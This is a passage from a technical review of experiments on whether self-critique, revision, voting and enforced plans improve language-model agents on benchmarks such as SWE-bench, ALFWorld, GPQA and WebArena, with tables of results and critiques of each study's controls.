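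By the paper's calculations, the rates found on the object-tracking puzzles would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%, so even perfect knowledge of where the errors are doesn't guarantee a gain. The paper's title also overstates how well models correct errors, since most of the wrong answers stayed wrong. The repair was a fresh attempt from the last good step, without any criticism.

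A smaller model trained to find errors might replace the human labels. Tyen and colleagues trained one on four of the puzzles and tested it on the fifth. It located 6% to 38% of the errors correctly. Their simulations suggested that restarting would help on most of the puzzles at an accuracy of about 60% to 70%.

A model may miss its own errors because it lacks the knowledge to correct them or because it fails to use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same mistake in either the user's message or the model's own reply. If the user's message states that 1 + 1 is 3, the model points out that the answer is 2, but if its own reply begins with that statement, it may end the reply without a correction.

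Tsui compared each model's accuracy after an error in its own reply with its accuracy after the same error in the user's message. The "blind spot" is the percentage by which the first accuracy falls below the second. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the 14-model average by 89.3%, which suggests that the models often had the knowledge to correct themselves but didn't use it.

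That result is encouraging for loops that show a draft to a critic as someone else's work. But the planted errors were often ones that a competent model wouldn't make. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these, so changing the attribution recovers some real errors, but not many. The blind-spot score also covers only answers that start out wrong, so it doesn't measure how many right answers adding "Wait" would turn wrong.

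### When the critic gets a list of what to look for

Even without gold labels, people may still help the model revise by giving the critic requirements that the first prompt left out. Huang and colleagues measured this weakness of Self-Refine on its sentence-writing task. Madaan and colleagues had reported that revision raised ChatGPT's score from 44 to 67. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller requirements into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and revising it with the original Self-Refine prompts lowered the score to 75.1.

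In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun and colleagues measured how much such instructions help with planning. Six open models from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families wrote either a complete plan or just the next step of a partly finished task. Then the same model, or the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, criticised the result, and the first model revised it. Half of the critics received only a general request for criticism. The others also received a list of six error types, such as breaking a constraint, misusing a tool or inventing facts. People had developed the list by inspecting failed plans, which a language model helped sort.

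These are the average changes across the six models, in percentage points:

| Critic | List of error types | Complete plans (23% correct at first) | Next steps (71% correct at first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | No | +3.4 | −7.9 |
| The same model | Yes | +21.7 | −5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | +14.8 | +3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | +30.8 | +4.7 |

For complete plans, self-criticism without the list added 3.4 points, and the list added another 18. Giving weaker models the list also helped more than replacing them as critics with a stronger model that had no list.

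The critics with the list had an unfair advantage, though, because the judge scored the plans on the same six error types and counted a plan as correct only if it had none of them. It is unclear how much of the gain would remain under a judge with different criteria.

The losses on next steps fit the arithmetic, since self-criticism without the list helped where accuracy started low and hurt where it started high. A single pair of rates (*c* of about 9% and *h* of about 15%) would produce both averages, though the true rates probably differ between the two tasks. Sun and colleagues attribute the losses to over-correction, because a next step is often simple and a model told to reflect on it may replace it with an unnecessary alternative.

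They also carried out some revised plans. In simulated tool-use tasks, GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with revised plans than with unrevised ones. On the benchmark τ²-bench, for example, unrevised plans earned an average reward of 0.56 to 0.62, and revision raised it by 0.03 to 0.07. But the critic in this test, Gemini 3 Pro, had access to reference solutions or success criteria that it was forbidden to reveal. Because this feedback came from outside, the result shows that better plans lead to better actions but leaves open whether a model can improve its plans alone.

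### Repair or a new attempt

A revised answer can be better than the draft even if the reviser learned nothing from the draft, because it may just have solved the problem again. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) describes an experiment to distinguish revising from re-solving. A weaker model writes a draft, and a stronger model then works under three conditions: it revises the draft, it answers the question without seeing a draft, or it "revises" a draft that has the right format but no relevant content.

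| Benchmark | Writer → reviser | Draft | Revises the draft | Answers afresh | Revises an empty draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite → GPT-5-mini | 61.6% | 79.3% | 76.3% | 74.7% |
| GPQA | GPT-4o-mini → Gemini 3 Flash | 33.3% | 87.4% | 89.9% | 90.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite → GPT-5-mini | 50.6% | 83.9% | 61.1% | 87.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o-mini → Gemini 3 Flash | 28.5% | 78.1% | 43.1% | 86.0% |

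On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the stronger model, GPT-5-mini, did about as well without the draft as with it. When revising, it corrected 51 of the 76 wrong drafts and changed 16 of the 122 right ones to wrong answers. Without seeing the drafts, it solved 38 of those 51 questions and failed 12 of those 16. Most of the apparent corrections and most of the apparent damage were therefore answers the model would have given anyway. Results on a harder set of expert questions followed the same pattern.

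The results were different in programming, where revising an empty stub beat writing the program from nothing by 26 and 43 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. Revising the weaker model's real drafts scored lower than revising the stub, by 3.1 points for one pair and 7.9 for the other. Ning and colleagues think a flawed program leads the reviser to keep bad decisions, such as fragile code for reading the input, while an empty one gives it a useful structure to fill in.

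The second half of that explanation is less certain. Unlike the fresh condition, the empty-draft condition includes a stub and tells the model to review the code carefully and look for errors. If the instruction explains the difference in results, the fresh attempt had a weaker prompt, which would be the same flaw that Huang and colleagues found in Self-Refine. Testing the instruction without the stub would help settle this.

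When the models swapped roles, a good draft helped a weaker reviser. GPT-4o-mini answered 34.3% of the GPQA questions correctly on its own and 57.6% when it revised Gemini 3 Flash's drafts. But 89.9% of those drafts were already correct, so anyone with access to both models would have done better to use the drafts unrevised.

All of these experiments pair two different models. When a model revises its own draft, the reviser is no more capable than the writer, so solving the problem again under the same conditions leaves expected accuracy unchanged. Any real gain has to come from the draft, the criticism, a better prompt or a way of choosing between the two answers. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati had raised a related objection in 2023. According to Ning and colleagues, they showed that sampling and selection could explain the apparent gains from repeated prompting, even if the content of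 the criticism contributed nothing. A system with a sound verifier, such as LLM-Modulo, gains from new attempts in this way because it can keep the first one that passes.

Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence that criticism does contribute, in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*. They used separate copies of Qwen3, in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, to write, criticise and revise. Even criticism from the smallest model beat revision with no criticism. The average advantage was 4.6 to 11.1 points on four benchmarks, which tested scheduling meetings, summarising news, solving logic puzzles and making code faster. Using a larger model as the critic added little further improvement.

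If the criticism itself helps, the critic's ability should matter more than it did. One explanation is that the small critic was good enough. When Yang and colleagues graded samples of criticism on the logic puzzles, 64% of the small critic's comments contained no misleading advice, compared with 70% of the largest critic's. Another explanation is that any plausible comment might prompt the reviser to work through the problem again. Giving the reviser an empty or generic comment, similar to Ning and colleagues' empty draft, would have tested this. The critics also had worked examples for each task, so some of their help came from people.

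### The same tokens spent on independent attempts

Revision uses extra queries that could instead go to more first attempts. The usual way to combine several attempts without an outside check is to take the most common answer. If three attempts were independent and each had an 80% chance of being right, at least two would be right 89.6% of the time. Attempts by the same model share some mistakes, so the gain is smaller. When GPT-3.5 answered GSM8K questions three times, taking the most common answer raised its accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%, whereas independent errors would have given at least 86%.

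Huang and colleagues found that a vote among separate responses scored higher than debate, a form of reflection in which several copies of a model read and respond to one another's answers. With three copies of GPT-3.5, one round of debate used six responses and scored 83.2%, while a vote among six separate responses scored 85.3%. After a second round, which brought the total to nine responses, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%.

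*What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) compared retries, revision and voting in tool-using agents. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and started from ReAct. The Reflexion agent could make up to seven attempts, with each retry following a written plan based on the last failure, and the program stopped it once its answer matched the gold label. In the single-revision design, a second query reviewed the finished trajectory and could rewrite the answer, without access to the label or new tool calls. The table shows each design's gain over plain ReAct in percentage points and its token use as a multiple of ReAct's.

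| Method | Uses gold labels | HotpotQA | FEVER (fact-checking) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | Yes | +7.7 (5.1×) | +16.2 (5.3×) | +9.0 (1.5×) |
| One revision | No | +0.9 (1.4×) | +1.5 (1.7×) | +10.2 (1.3×) |
| Vote among three attempts | No | +6.1 (3.0×) | +1.1 (3.1×) | +3.5 (3.1×) |
| Model combines three attempts | No | +4.4 (3.9×) | +4.5 (4.3×) | +12.0 (3.8×) |

On HotpotQA, voting achieved most of Reflexion's gain using 60% as many tokens and no gold label. A single revision produced almost no gain. When an agent had searched for the wrong thing, its trajectory lacked the fact it needed, and a critic that can't search couldn't supply it. These differences are uncertain because scores varied by a few points between runs.

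Reflexion's 16-point gain on FEVER may come largely from the labels. The benchmark has only three possible verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. An agent that merely varied its answer would often succeed, because it gets seven attempts and a program stops it when it reaches the right verdict. Simhadri warns that without the labels Reflexion would be less accurate and would probably cost more. The retries did solve 40 FEVER and 11 HotpotQA questions that no other method solved, though the labels bias that comparison too. Nearly all of the most expensive runs were failures that used up every attempt.

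The GSM8K results are the strongest evidence for unaided self-correction in any of these experiments. One revision raised accuracy from 75.7% to 85.9% with only 28% more tokens, and it beat voting with less than half as many tokens. Simhadri explains that a wrong maths answer often comes from a slip in reasoning, which the critic can find using only the text it already has.

Revision may only have made up for a handicap created by the agent format, which required the model to use a calculator tool and finish within seven steps. GPT-4 had answered 95.5% of its GSM8K questions correctly on the first try in 2023, so 75.7% is a low score for a much newer model, and the format may have made it miss questions it could easily solve. Revision would still help someone who has to use such a format, but fixing the first attempt might take less work.

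### Which premises of the case for reflection survive

Checking is easier than producing for some tasks, but this supports the argument less than it seems to, because a task that is easy for people to check can still be hard for a model to check. Tyen and colleagues' puzzles were easy for people to check, yet GPT-4 failed to judge nearly half of the solutions correctly.

The weakest premise is that models can check their own work. Self-checking failed in all of Huang and colleagues' tests and on the real errors in Tsui's. It worked better when the critic had a list of errors to look for, or when the fault lay in a short calculation. The older results don't apply to models trained to correct themselves, such as reasoning models. Even the newer experiments used models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, not the strongest models of late 2026.

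Repair holds up better if the reviser is strong enough. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the drafts and the criticism while the reviser's size varied. Revision made the result worse than the draft in 12 of 30 cases, all with revisers of 8 billion parameters or fewer. In 41 of the 50 failures they examined from the smallest reviser, the criticism wasn't misleading, but the reviser changed parts of the answer that were already right. The larger revisers usually made only the requested changes. Their gains may be somewhat inflated, because each query could produce at most 700 tokens, and a model that ran short of room in its draft got more in the revision.

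Those failures suggest that the argument also depends on the usually unstated premise that revision must not make right answers wrong. As models improve, avoiding this damage matters more than repairing wrong answers. With *c* = 0.20, a model that is right 95% of the time loses accuracy if revision makes more than about 1% of its right answers wrong.

A builder therefore can't tell from a model's general ability whether a revision step will help. That depends on *a*, *c* and *h* for the task, and measuring them requires a sample of problems with known answers. Someone has to collect those answers before the loop is switched on, even if it then runs without them.

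## Experiments that remove, alter or enforce the plan

Researchers can test how a plan affects an agent by removing the plan and measuring what changes, as they do with a revision step. They can also edit the plan or change how much control it has over the agent.

An executor can receive a plan as advice or as control flow. As advice, the plan is text in the prompt, and the model may or may not follow it at each step. With control flow, a program works through the plan and gives the model one step at a time.

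```
# the plan as advice
repeat until done:
    action = model(task, plan, record so far)

# the plan as control flow
for each step in plan:
    repeat until the step is done or its limit is reached:
        action = model(step, record so far)
```

ReWOO and AdaPlanner used control flow to enforce the plan. Many coding agents, including SWE-agent, OpenHands and Trae Agent, instead have a workflow that their builders wrote into the prompt as advice.

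### Removing a workflow that people wrote

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of giving an agent a plan as advice, using 21,120 trajectories from SWE-agent. SWE-agent's standard workflow has four phases: navigation, reproduction (with a new test), patching and validation. The researchers compared eight versions of this workflow on four models, mostly using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from public software projects.

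To measure how closely an agent followed the workflow, a program labelled each action with its phase and calculated three scores:

- Coverage is the share of the planned phases that occur at least once.
- Order is the share of the planned phases that first occur in the right sequence.
- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of all phases, planned or unplanned. It falls when the agent does something the workflow doesn't mention.

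Compliance is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together.

In one trajectory, the agent spent its first four steps trying to reproduce the bug. It began reading the code at step 5, edited it at step 8 and began validating at step 10. Navigation, reproduction, patching and validation therefore first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10, and coverage is 1 because all four phases occur. The longest rising sequence in those numbers is 1, 8, 10, which includes three of the four phases, so order is 0.75. With no unplanned actions, fidelity is 1 and compliance is ∛(1 × 0.75 × 1), or 0.91, but the patch failed. If the agent had also run the project's existing tests, fidelity would have been 4/5 and compliance 0.84, even though running those tests is good practice.

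The scale is lenient towards skipped work. An agent that goes straight from reading the code to patching it completes only half the workflow but gets a compliance score of 0.63, based on 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity.

Removing the whole workflow lowered the success rate of every model, but by very different amounts.

| Model | Bugs fixed with the standard workflow | Effect of removing it | Bugs fixed only without it | Of those, fixed consistently | Bugs with the same outcome in three standard runs |
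|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | Small drop | 28 | 16 | 308 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | Small drop | 34 | 4 | 401 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | Largest drop | 11 | 7 | 287 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | Substantial drop | 23 | 4 | 323 |

The agents' behavior without the workflow helps explain the difference. Devstral-small went through all four phases in most runs, and GPT-5 mini went through most of the phases but often skipped reproduction. The two DeepSeek models mostly read the code, patched it and stopped. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini had apparently learned something close to the workflow in training, so the prompt added less for them.

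DeepSeek-R1 followed the workflow least closely of the models tested, but its performance fell the most when the workflow was removed. An agent may therefore benefit from a plan that it follows only loosely. Liu and colleagues suggest that the workflow kept the model's reasoning directed at the goal, since runs without it were shorter and ended too soon.

The workflow also did some harm. In the cases Liu and colleagues inspected, the agent followed the instruction to reproduce the bug, wrote a faulty test and then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the instruction, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. It may have memorized the fix, because models can encounter these public bugs and their solutions in training.

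For three of the models, average compliance was higher in successful runs than in failed ones, but by at most 0.04. GPT-5 mini complied more in failed runs, because it skipped reproduction on easy bugs and followed the workflow more closely on hard ones. Bug difficulty affects both compliance and success, so the comparison of runs with and without the workflow is better evidence that the workflow helps.

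### Shortening, extending and reordering the workflow

Liu and colleagues concluded that a workflow with one phase missing is worse than no workflow. GPT-5 mini did much worse when they removed validation, and both GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did notably worse when they removed reproduction.

An incomplete plan may work as an instruction to skip the missing steps. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced the bug more consistently with no workflow than with one that omitted only the reproduction phase. People who write a partial plan can therefore keep a model from taking a useful step that it would otherwise have taken.

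DeepSeek-R1's results shouldn't count towards this conclusion. When the workflow left out reproduction, R1 wrote tool calls in the wrong format in 349 runs, and many of those runs ended early. The same thing happened in 413 runs when Liu and colleagues kept all four phases and added a summary of the changes at the end. That workflow was still complete, so R1's failures probably come from a general sensitivity to changes in the prompt.

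For the other three models, the summary made almost no difference. An instruction to run the project's existing tests at the start and end also changed little for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which often ran them anyway. DeepSeek-V3 did worse with this instruction, apparently because long test reports early in the run drew it away from finding the bug and towards fixing the test environment.

Moving reproduction to after the patch raised the number of bugs that DeepSeek-V3 fixed from 191 to 196. But its results differed on 177 bugs across three runs with the same workflow, so five more fixes are weak evidence of an improvement. On the 323 bugs with stable results, the new order changed its success rate from 38.3% to 38%. Devstral-small kept reproducing bugs before patching them, despite the new instruction.

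Repeating the standard workflow every five steps improved results, which fits the idea that a plan loses influence as the prompt fills up with code and error messages. However, the reminders may not have worked by making agents comply, since average compliance rose by at most 0.02 for the three models other than R1.

The workflow may also suit SWE-bench Verified unusually well. On 31 harder bugs from SWE-bench Pro, which models are less likely to have seen in training, compliance was 13% lower on average. Agents gave up early on reproducing bugs or alternated between reading and patching. Liu and colleagues chose bugs that at least one model could fix with the standard workflow, so the results on this set aren't a fair estimate of how often the workflow helps.

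### When the model writes the advice

A plan the model writes for a particular task could be more useful than a standard workflow, since it can name the objects and steps involved. Oota and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified and two sets of web tasks, WebArena and Mind2Web. A ReAct agent received either the task alone or the task and a plan the same model had written.

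The plan changed the success rate by −2.4 to +4.4 percentage points across twelve combinations of model and benchmark, raising it in six and lowering it in the other six.

One reason is that the agents often didn't follow the plan, especially if it was long. On ALFWorld, they carried out every step in order for 37% to 50% of the plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

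These figures are rough. A program matched planned steps to actions, and when two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld trajectories, they agreed on only 71. The program agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other. Departing from a plan can also be sensible, such as when a step turns out to be unnecessary.

In one trajectory, the agent has to heat a tomato and throw it away. Its plan allows for the tomato being in the fridge or on the countertop. The agent checks the fridge, then finds the tomato on the countertop and takes it to the microwave. Although the plan was good enough, the agent then spends 15 actions there, repeatedly opening and closing the door and trying to heat the tomato, because nothing in the loop makes it move on to the bin.

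Agents can also follow a plan closely without doing better. *The Default Trap* (2026) reports 1,080 runs in which tool-using agents had either no plan or one of two plans that put different actions first. In retail tasks, one model, Luna, chose a given action 93 percentage points more often with one plan than with the other. Yet Luna succeeded in 80.0% of runs without a plan and in 77.8% and 75.6% with the two plans. Across three models in the retail and airline tasks, a plan changed success by between −6.7 and +5.1 percentage points, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero. In a third set of tasks, AgentDojo, one of the plans lowered a Gemini model's success from 100% to 80.6%.

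### Turning the plan into control flow

Oota and colleagues then replaced the general ReAct loop with four executors, each built around a different kind of plan.

- **Predefined** carries out a fixed list of steps and never changes it.
- **Sequential** carries out one step, looks at the result and revises the rest of the plan if necessary.
- **Hierarchical** splits the task into subgoals, passes them to separate workers and combines the results.
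- **Search** writes up to four competing plans, tries each one from a fresh start and has a model choose the best attempt. The judging model scores summaries of the attempts against criteria based on the task, without access to the correct result.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on three of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | No plan | Plan as advice | Predefined | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search |
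|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 79.6 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4-26B | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 49.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 44.2 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 23.9 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
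| SWE-bench Verified | Gemma-4-26B | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 21.1 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6-35B | 33.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 31.5 | 39.5 | 57.7 |
| WebArena | Gemma-4-26B | 31.8 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.8 | 30.6 |

On Mind2Web, every score was below 15%. Gemma's score rose from 5.1% without a plan to 14.7% in the Predefined condition, while the other two models gained at most one percentage point.

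In the headline result, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on ALFWorld rose from 48.0% with a plan as advice to 91.8% with Search, but Search changes several things at once. Predefined comes closer to testing enforcement alone, because it adds no replanning, workers or extra attempts. It raised DeepSeek's score by 7.6 points on ALFWorld, barely changed it on SWE-bench and lowered it by 10 points on WebArena. Making an agent follow a fixed plan can hurt when websites don't behave as the plan assumes. Gemma gained much more from Predefined on ALFWorld than DeepSeek did, so a weaker model may need enforcement more.

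Hierarchical's results are the strongest evidence that a different control flow can help without several attempts at the whole task. It beat both versions of ReAct with all three models on ALFWorld, SWE-bench and WebArena. But it also made more model queries and used more tokens than ReAct, and Oota and colleagues did not test ReAct with an equal amount of computation.

Hierarchical often succeeded without completing its plans. With DeepSeek on ALFWorld, it solved 84% of tasks but finished every planned step in only 37%. On SWE-bench, it scored highest even though it completed an average of two out of about fourteen steps per task. Splitting the work into smaller pieces may have helped even when the agent never reached most of them.

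The ReAct baseline also looks weak. PaLM-540B won 71% of ALFWorld games in 2022 with human-written examples, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, won 44% with no examples and a limit of 24 actions. Some of what the executors added may have made up for the missing examples.

### How much of the gain comes from extra attempts

Search tried an average of 3.3 plans per ALFWorld task with DeepSeek. To test whether the extra attempts explained its advantage, Oota and colleagues ran ReAct three times from a fresh start and had the same kind of judge choose one attempt. They also counted how often at least one of the three attempts succeeded, the score a perfect judge would get.

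| Benchmark | Model | ReAct once | Three attempts, chosen by the judge | Three attempts, perfect judge | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.0 | 52.6 | 60.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5 | 66.4 | 75.8 | 79.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4 | 41.0 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9 | 30.4 | 38.1 | 29.6 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5 | 45.2 | 59.4 | 58.0 |
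| WebArena | Qwen3.6-35B | 33.2 | 38.6 | 54.8 | 57.7 |

Extra attempts don't explain DeepSeek's gain on ALFWorld. Even with a perfect judge choosing among its attempts, ReAct would have solved only 60% of tasks. On SWE-bench, repeated ReAct did slightly better than Search, so planning added nothing there beyond extra attempts. Search kept a clear lead on WebArena, though it had close to four attempts per task and ReAct had three.

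Variation between attempts may explain much of the ALFWorld result. If ReAct's three attempts had failed independently, at least one would have succeeded on 82% of tasks. The actual figure was 60%, so ReAct evidently kept failing the same tasks. Predefined solved 55.6% of tasks with a single plan. At that rate, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed on 91% of tasks, which is almost exactly what Search achieved. Real attempts are never fully independent and the judge isn't perfect, so this is only a plausible explanation. Running Predefined three times with the same judge would test it, but the study has no such control.

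Like Reflexion's retries, Search also needs a task that the agent can restart.

### Judging plans and choosing executors

Higher-rated plans did not reliably lead to more success in ALFWorld, which suggests that a plan's content is not what matters most. Oota and colleagues had a model rate the plans from 0 to 3 for qualities such as completeness, order and efficiency. Across individual tasks, the correlation between rating and success was never above 0.18. In the same analysis, DeepSeek's plans for the ReAct agent averaged 2.84 and led to success 48% of the time, while its plans for Search averaged 2.53 and led to success 91% of the time.

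This is weaker evidence against the value of good plans than it seems. Most of the average ratings were between 2.4 and 2.9, so there was little variation to correlate with success. The judge, Gemma-4-26B, saw only the goal, the tools and the plan, so unlike a formal validator, it couldn't tell whether each step would work. The result mainly shows that builders can't use this kind of rating to predict success.

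When models chose the kind of plan for each task by selecting an executor, they scored lower than the best single executor in eleven of twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was on WebArena, where Gemma scored 43.2% with its own choices and 37.8% with Hierarchical, the best single executor. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek scored 72.1% with its own choices, almost 20 points below its score with Search.

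To check whether the choices depended on the task, Oota and colleagues kept the number of times each model chose each executor but shuffled the choices among tasks. DeepSeek's expected score on ALFWorld was 74.5% after shuffling, slightly higher than with its actual choices. Across the ten combinations they tested, no model's actual choices scored reliably higher than its shuffled ones.

More reasoning before the choice didn't consistently help, and it lowered DeepSeek's ALFWorld score from 72.1% to 65.6%. Examples of tasks paired with suitable executors then raised the score to 81.2%. The gains on the other three benchmarks were at most 5.4 points. The examples came from earlier runs with known outcomes, so they also relied on outside feedback.

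Even a perfect choice of executor for each task might add little. With DeepSeek on ALFWorld, choosing perfectly among the four executors would solve 95.3% of tasks, while running Search three times and counting any success solved 97.8%. On most of the other benchmarks, three runs of the best executor came within about two points of a perfect choice among all four. A builder who tries the executors on a sample of tasks and keeps the best one may lose little compared with choosing perfectly for each task.

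### Giving web agents a plan that people wrote

Another way to separate planning from execution is to give the agent a plan from a person who knows the task. If the agent still fails, a better planner alone won't fix the failure. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested this on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store.

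Aghzal and colleagues compared reference plans with plans that GPT-5-nano wrote from the request alone, either in ordinary English or in PDDL. GPT-5-nano also drafted the short reference plans, using the points an agent must pass through in each task, which experts had already marked. Aghzal and colleagues then checked and corrected these drafts by hand.

| | Human-based plan | Model's plan in English | Model's plan in PDDL |
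|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of subgoals | 3.0 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Average number of actions when carried out | 7.1 | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| Human steps matched exactly | – | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Human steps split into smaller ones | – | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Human steps missing | – | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Model's steps with no human equivalent | – | 29.4% | 15.4% |

The model rarely omitted a necessary step. Its main error was adding unnecessary ones, which PDDL's stricter format reduced. Agents did better with the human-based plans than with the English ones, and the PDDL plans came close to the human-based ones.

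Even with the human-based plans, these agents failed most tasks. GPT-5-nano completed 36.4%, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17.3%. These are small models, and GPT-5-nano also judged whether each task had succeeded, so the exact rates may not carry over to stronger agents.

Many failures occurred when the model turned a subgoal into clicks and typing. With GPT-5-nano, 34.2% of all actions had no effect on the page, and 32% of its attempts to go directly to a URL led to a page that didn't exist. When the model had to write out each action in full, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with only 2% when it picked from a numbered list of the actions available on the page. A harness designer can prevent that kind of error without changing the plan, although the model may still pick the wrong action.

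Letting the agent revise its plan once after exploring the site improved success substantially for GPT-5-nano. Yet the revised plans were less like the human-based ones. For example, the share of human steps missing from the PDDL plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Some may have been missing because the agent had already completed them. Revising a plan to reflect what the agent has found can also make it more useful, even if it becomes less like a person's. But replanning gave the agent another chance at the task, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that extra chance from the benefit of a better plan.

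*Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025) describes a similar approach to fixing bugs. The agent first attempts the task, then a model analyses that attempt and writes a high-level plan for the next one. Here, too, the agent gets a second attempt as well as a plan. This approach improved results on SWE-bench Verified with several models and agent designs, reaching 74% when different models handled different stages.

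### Who supplied the useful structure

In Liu and colleagues' study, the useful structure came from the people who wrote the workflow, and probably also from similar workflows that some of the models had learned in training.

The people who wrote the executors deserve much of the credit for the gains that Oota and colleagues report. The models wrote plans in both the advice and the control-flow conditions, so the ability to write a plan can't explain the difference between them. People decided which executors could replan, gave subgoals to separate workers, capped the number of competing plans and had a judge choose between attempts. Within that structure, the models divided tasks into subgoals, chose how many plans to try and wrote the steps. This work must have mattered to some extent, since no executor could have solved the tasks without it.

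In web tasks, experts supplied plans that worked better than the model's own English plans, and harness designers supplied the list of actions that prevented most invalid actions. The model's clearest contribution was revising a plan after seeing the site.

None of these studies separates the value of a plan's content from that of the executor that carries it out. A study could separate them by running Oota and colleagues' executors on a person's plan, the model's plan and a generic plan that fits any task of the same kind. If the generic plan did as well as the model's, most of the benefit would come from the executor. If the person's plan did much better than the model's, better planning could still improve results.

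## Experiments that compare planning and reflection in one system

Planning and reflection results from separate papers are hard to compare because the papers use different models, tasks and harnesses. A few studies have put both methods into one system, but their results differ on which helps more.

### Advice before the code or review after it

In *Review Beats Planning*, Miller (2026) tested two open models on programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which specialises in code, wrote the programs, and Qwen3-32B, a larger general model that can reason at length, either planned or reviewed them. In the planning version, the larger model described a suitable algorithm and the edge cases, and the smaller model then wrote the program with that advice in its prompt. In the review version, the smaller model wrote a program first, the larger model looked for bugs, and the smaller model fixed the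 bugs that the larger one found. Miller ran both versions on HumanEval+, which has the same 164 problems as HumanEval but many more tests for each.

| Set-up | Basic tests (HumanEval) | Extra tests (HumanEval+) |
|---|---|---|
| Coder alone | 81.1% | 78.0% |
| Larger model alone | 89.0% | 84.1% |
| Plan, then code | 80.5% | 75.6% |
| Code, then review and fix | 89.6% | 87.8% |
| The same, plus up to three retries using the examples in the problem | 93.3% | 90.2% |

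On HumanEval+, having the larger model review the coder's work raised the coder's score by 9.8 points, while having it plan lowered the score by 2.4 points, or four problems. Anyone who can run both models could instead have the larger one write the program, and review beat that option by only 3.7 points, or six problems, and by one problem on the basic tests. The comparison is also uneven because Miller turned on the larger model's long reasoning when it planned or reviewed but not when it worked alone. With reasoning on, it might have done as well by itself.

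The planning failures were often trivial. Miller counts 15 problems that the coder solved alone but failed with a plan, and 14 that it solved only with a plan. This net loss of one matches the results on the basic tests, not those on HumanEval+. In seven of the 15, the planner suggested a library function and the coder used it without importing the library. In another, the planner corrected a deliberately misspelled argument name, "delimeter", so the program no longer matched the tests. In five more, the plan was a good idea but the coder implemented it wrongly. In the last two, the planner raised edge cases that didn't exist.

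A few lines of code in the harness could add missing imports. If the seven programs had no other fault, this would have raised the planning version's score on the basic tests to 139 problems, six more than the coder alone solved. Miller gave the coder a list of allowed imports, but describes doing so only for the review version. The experiment therefore shows only that one kind of advice suited one coder badly, which is a much narrower finding than the title suggests.

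Review also helped far less on MBPP+, a set of 378 problems that mostly come with a one-line description and a single example. It raised the coder's score there from 67.5% to 69.8%. HumanEval+ problems have detailed descriptions, types and several examples, and Miller argues that a reviewer needs this detail to judge whether a program is right. Having the larger model write the missing examples and edge cases first left the MBPP+ score at 69.8%. Skipping review for problems with thin specifications lowered it to 69.0%.

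If Miller is right about the cause, the people who wrote the HumanEval descriptions supplied much of what made review work, and the model couldn't supply it for itself. But the two benchmarks differ in more than their level of detail. Removing the examples from HumanEval+ problems would be a cleaner test. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which models looked for 150 errors planted in 30 documents and programs. Withholding the requirements raised the scores of the two weaker reviewers but not the strongest. Those differences weren't tested for significance, but they don't support a simple rule that more detail improves review.

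### Planning and reflection written as program code
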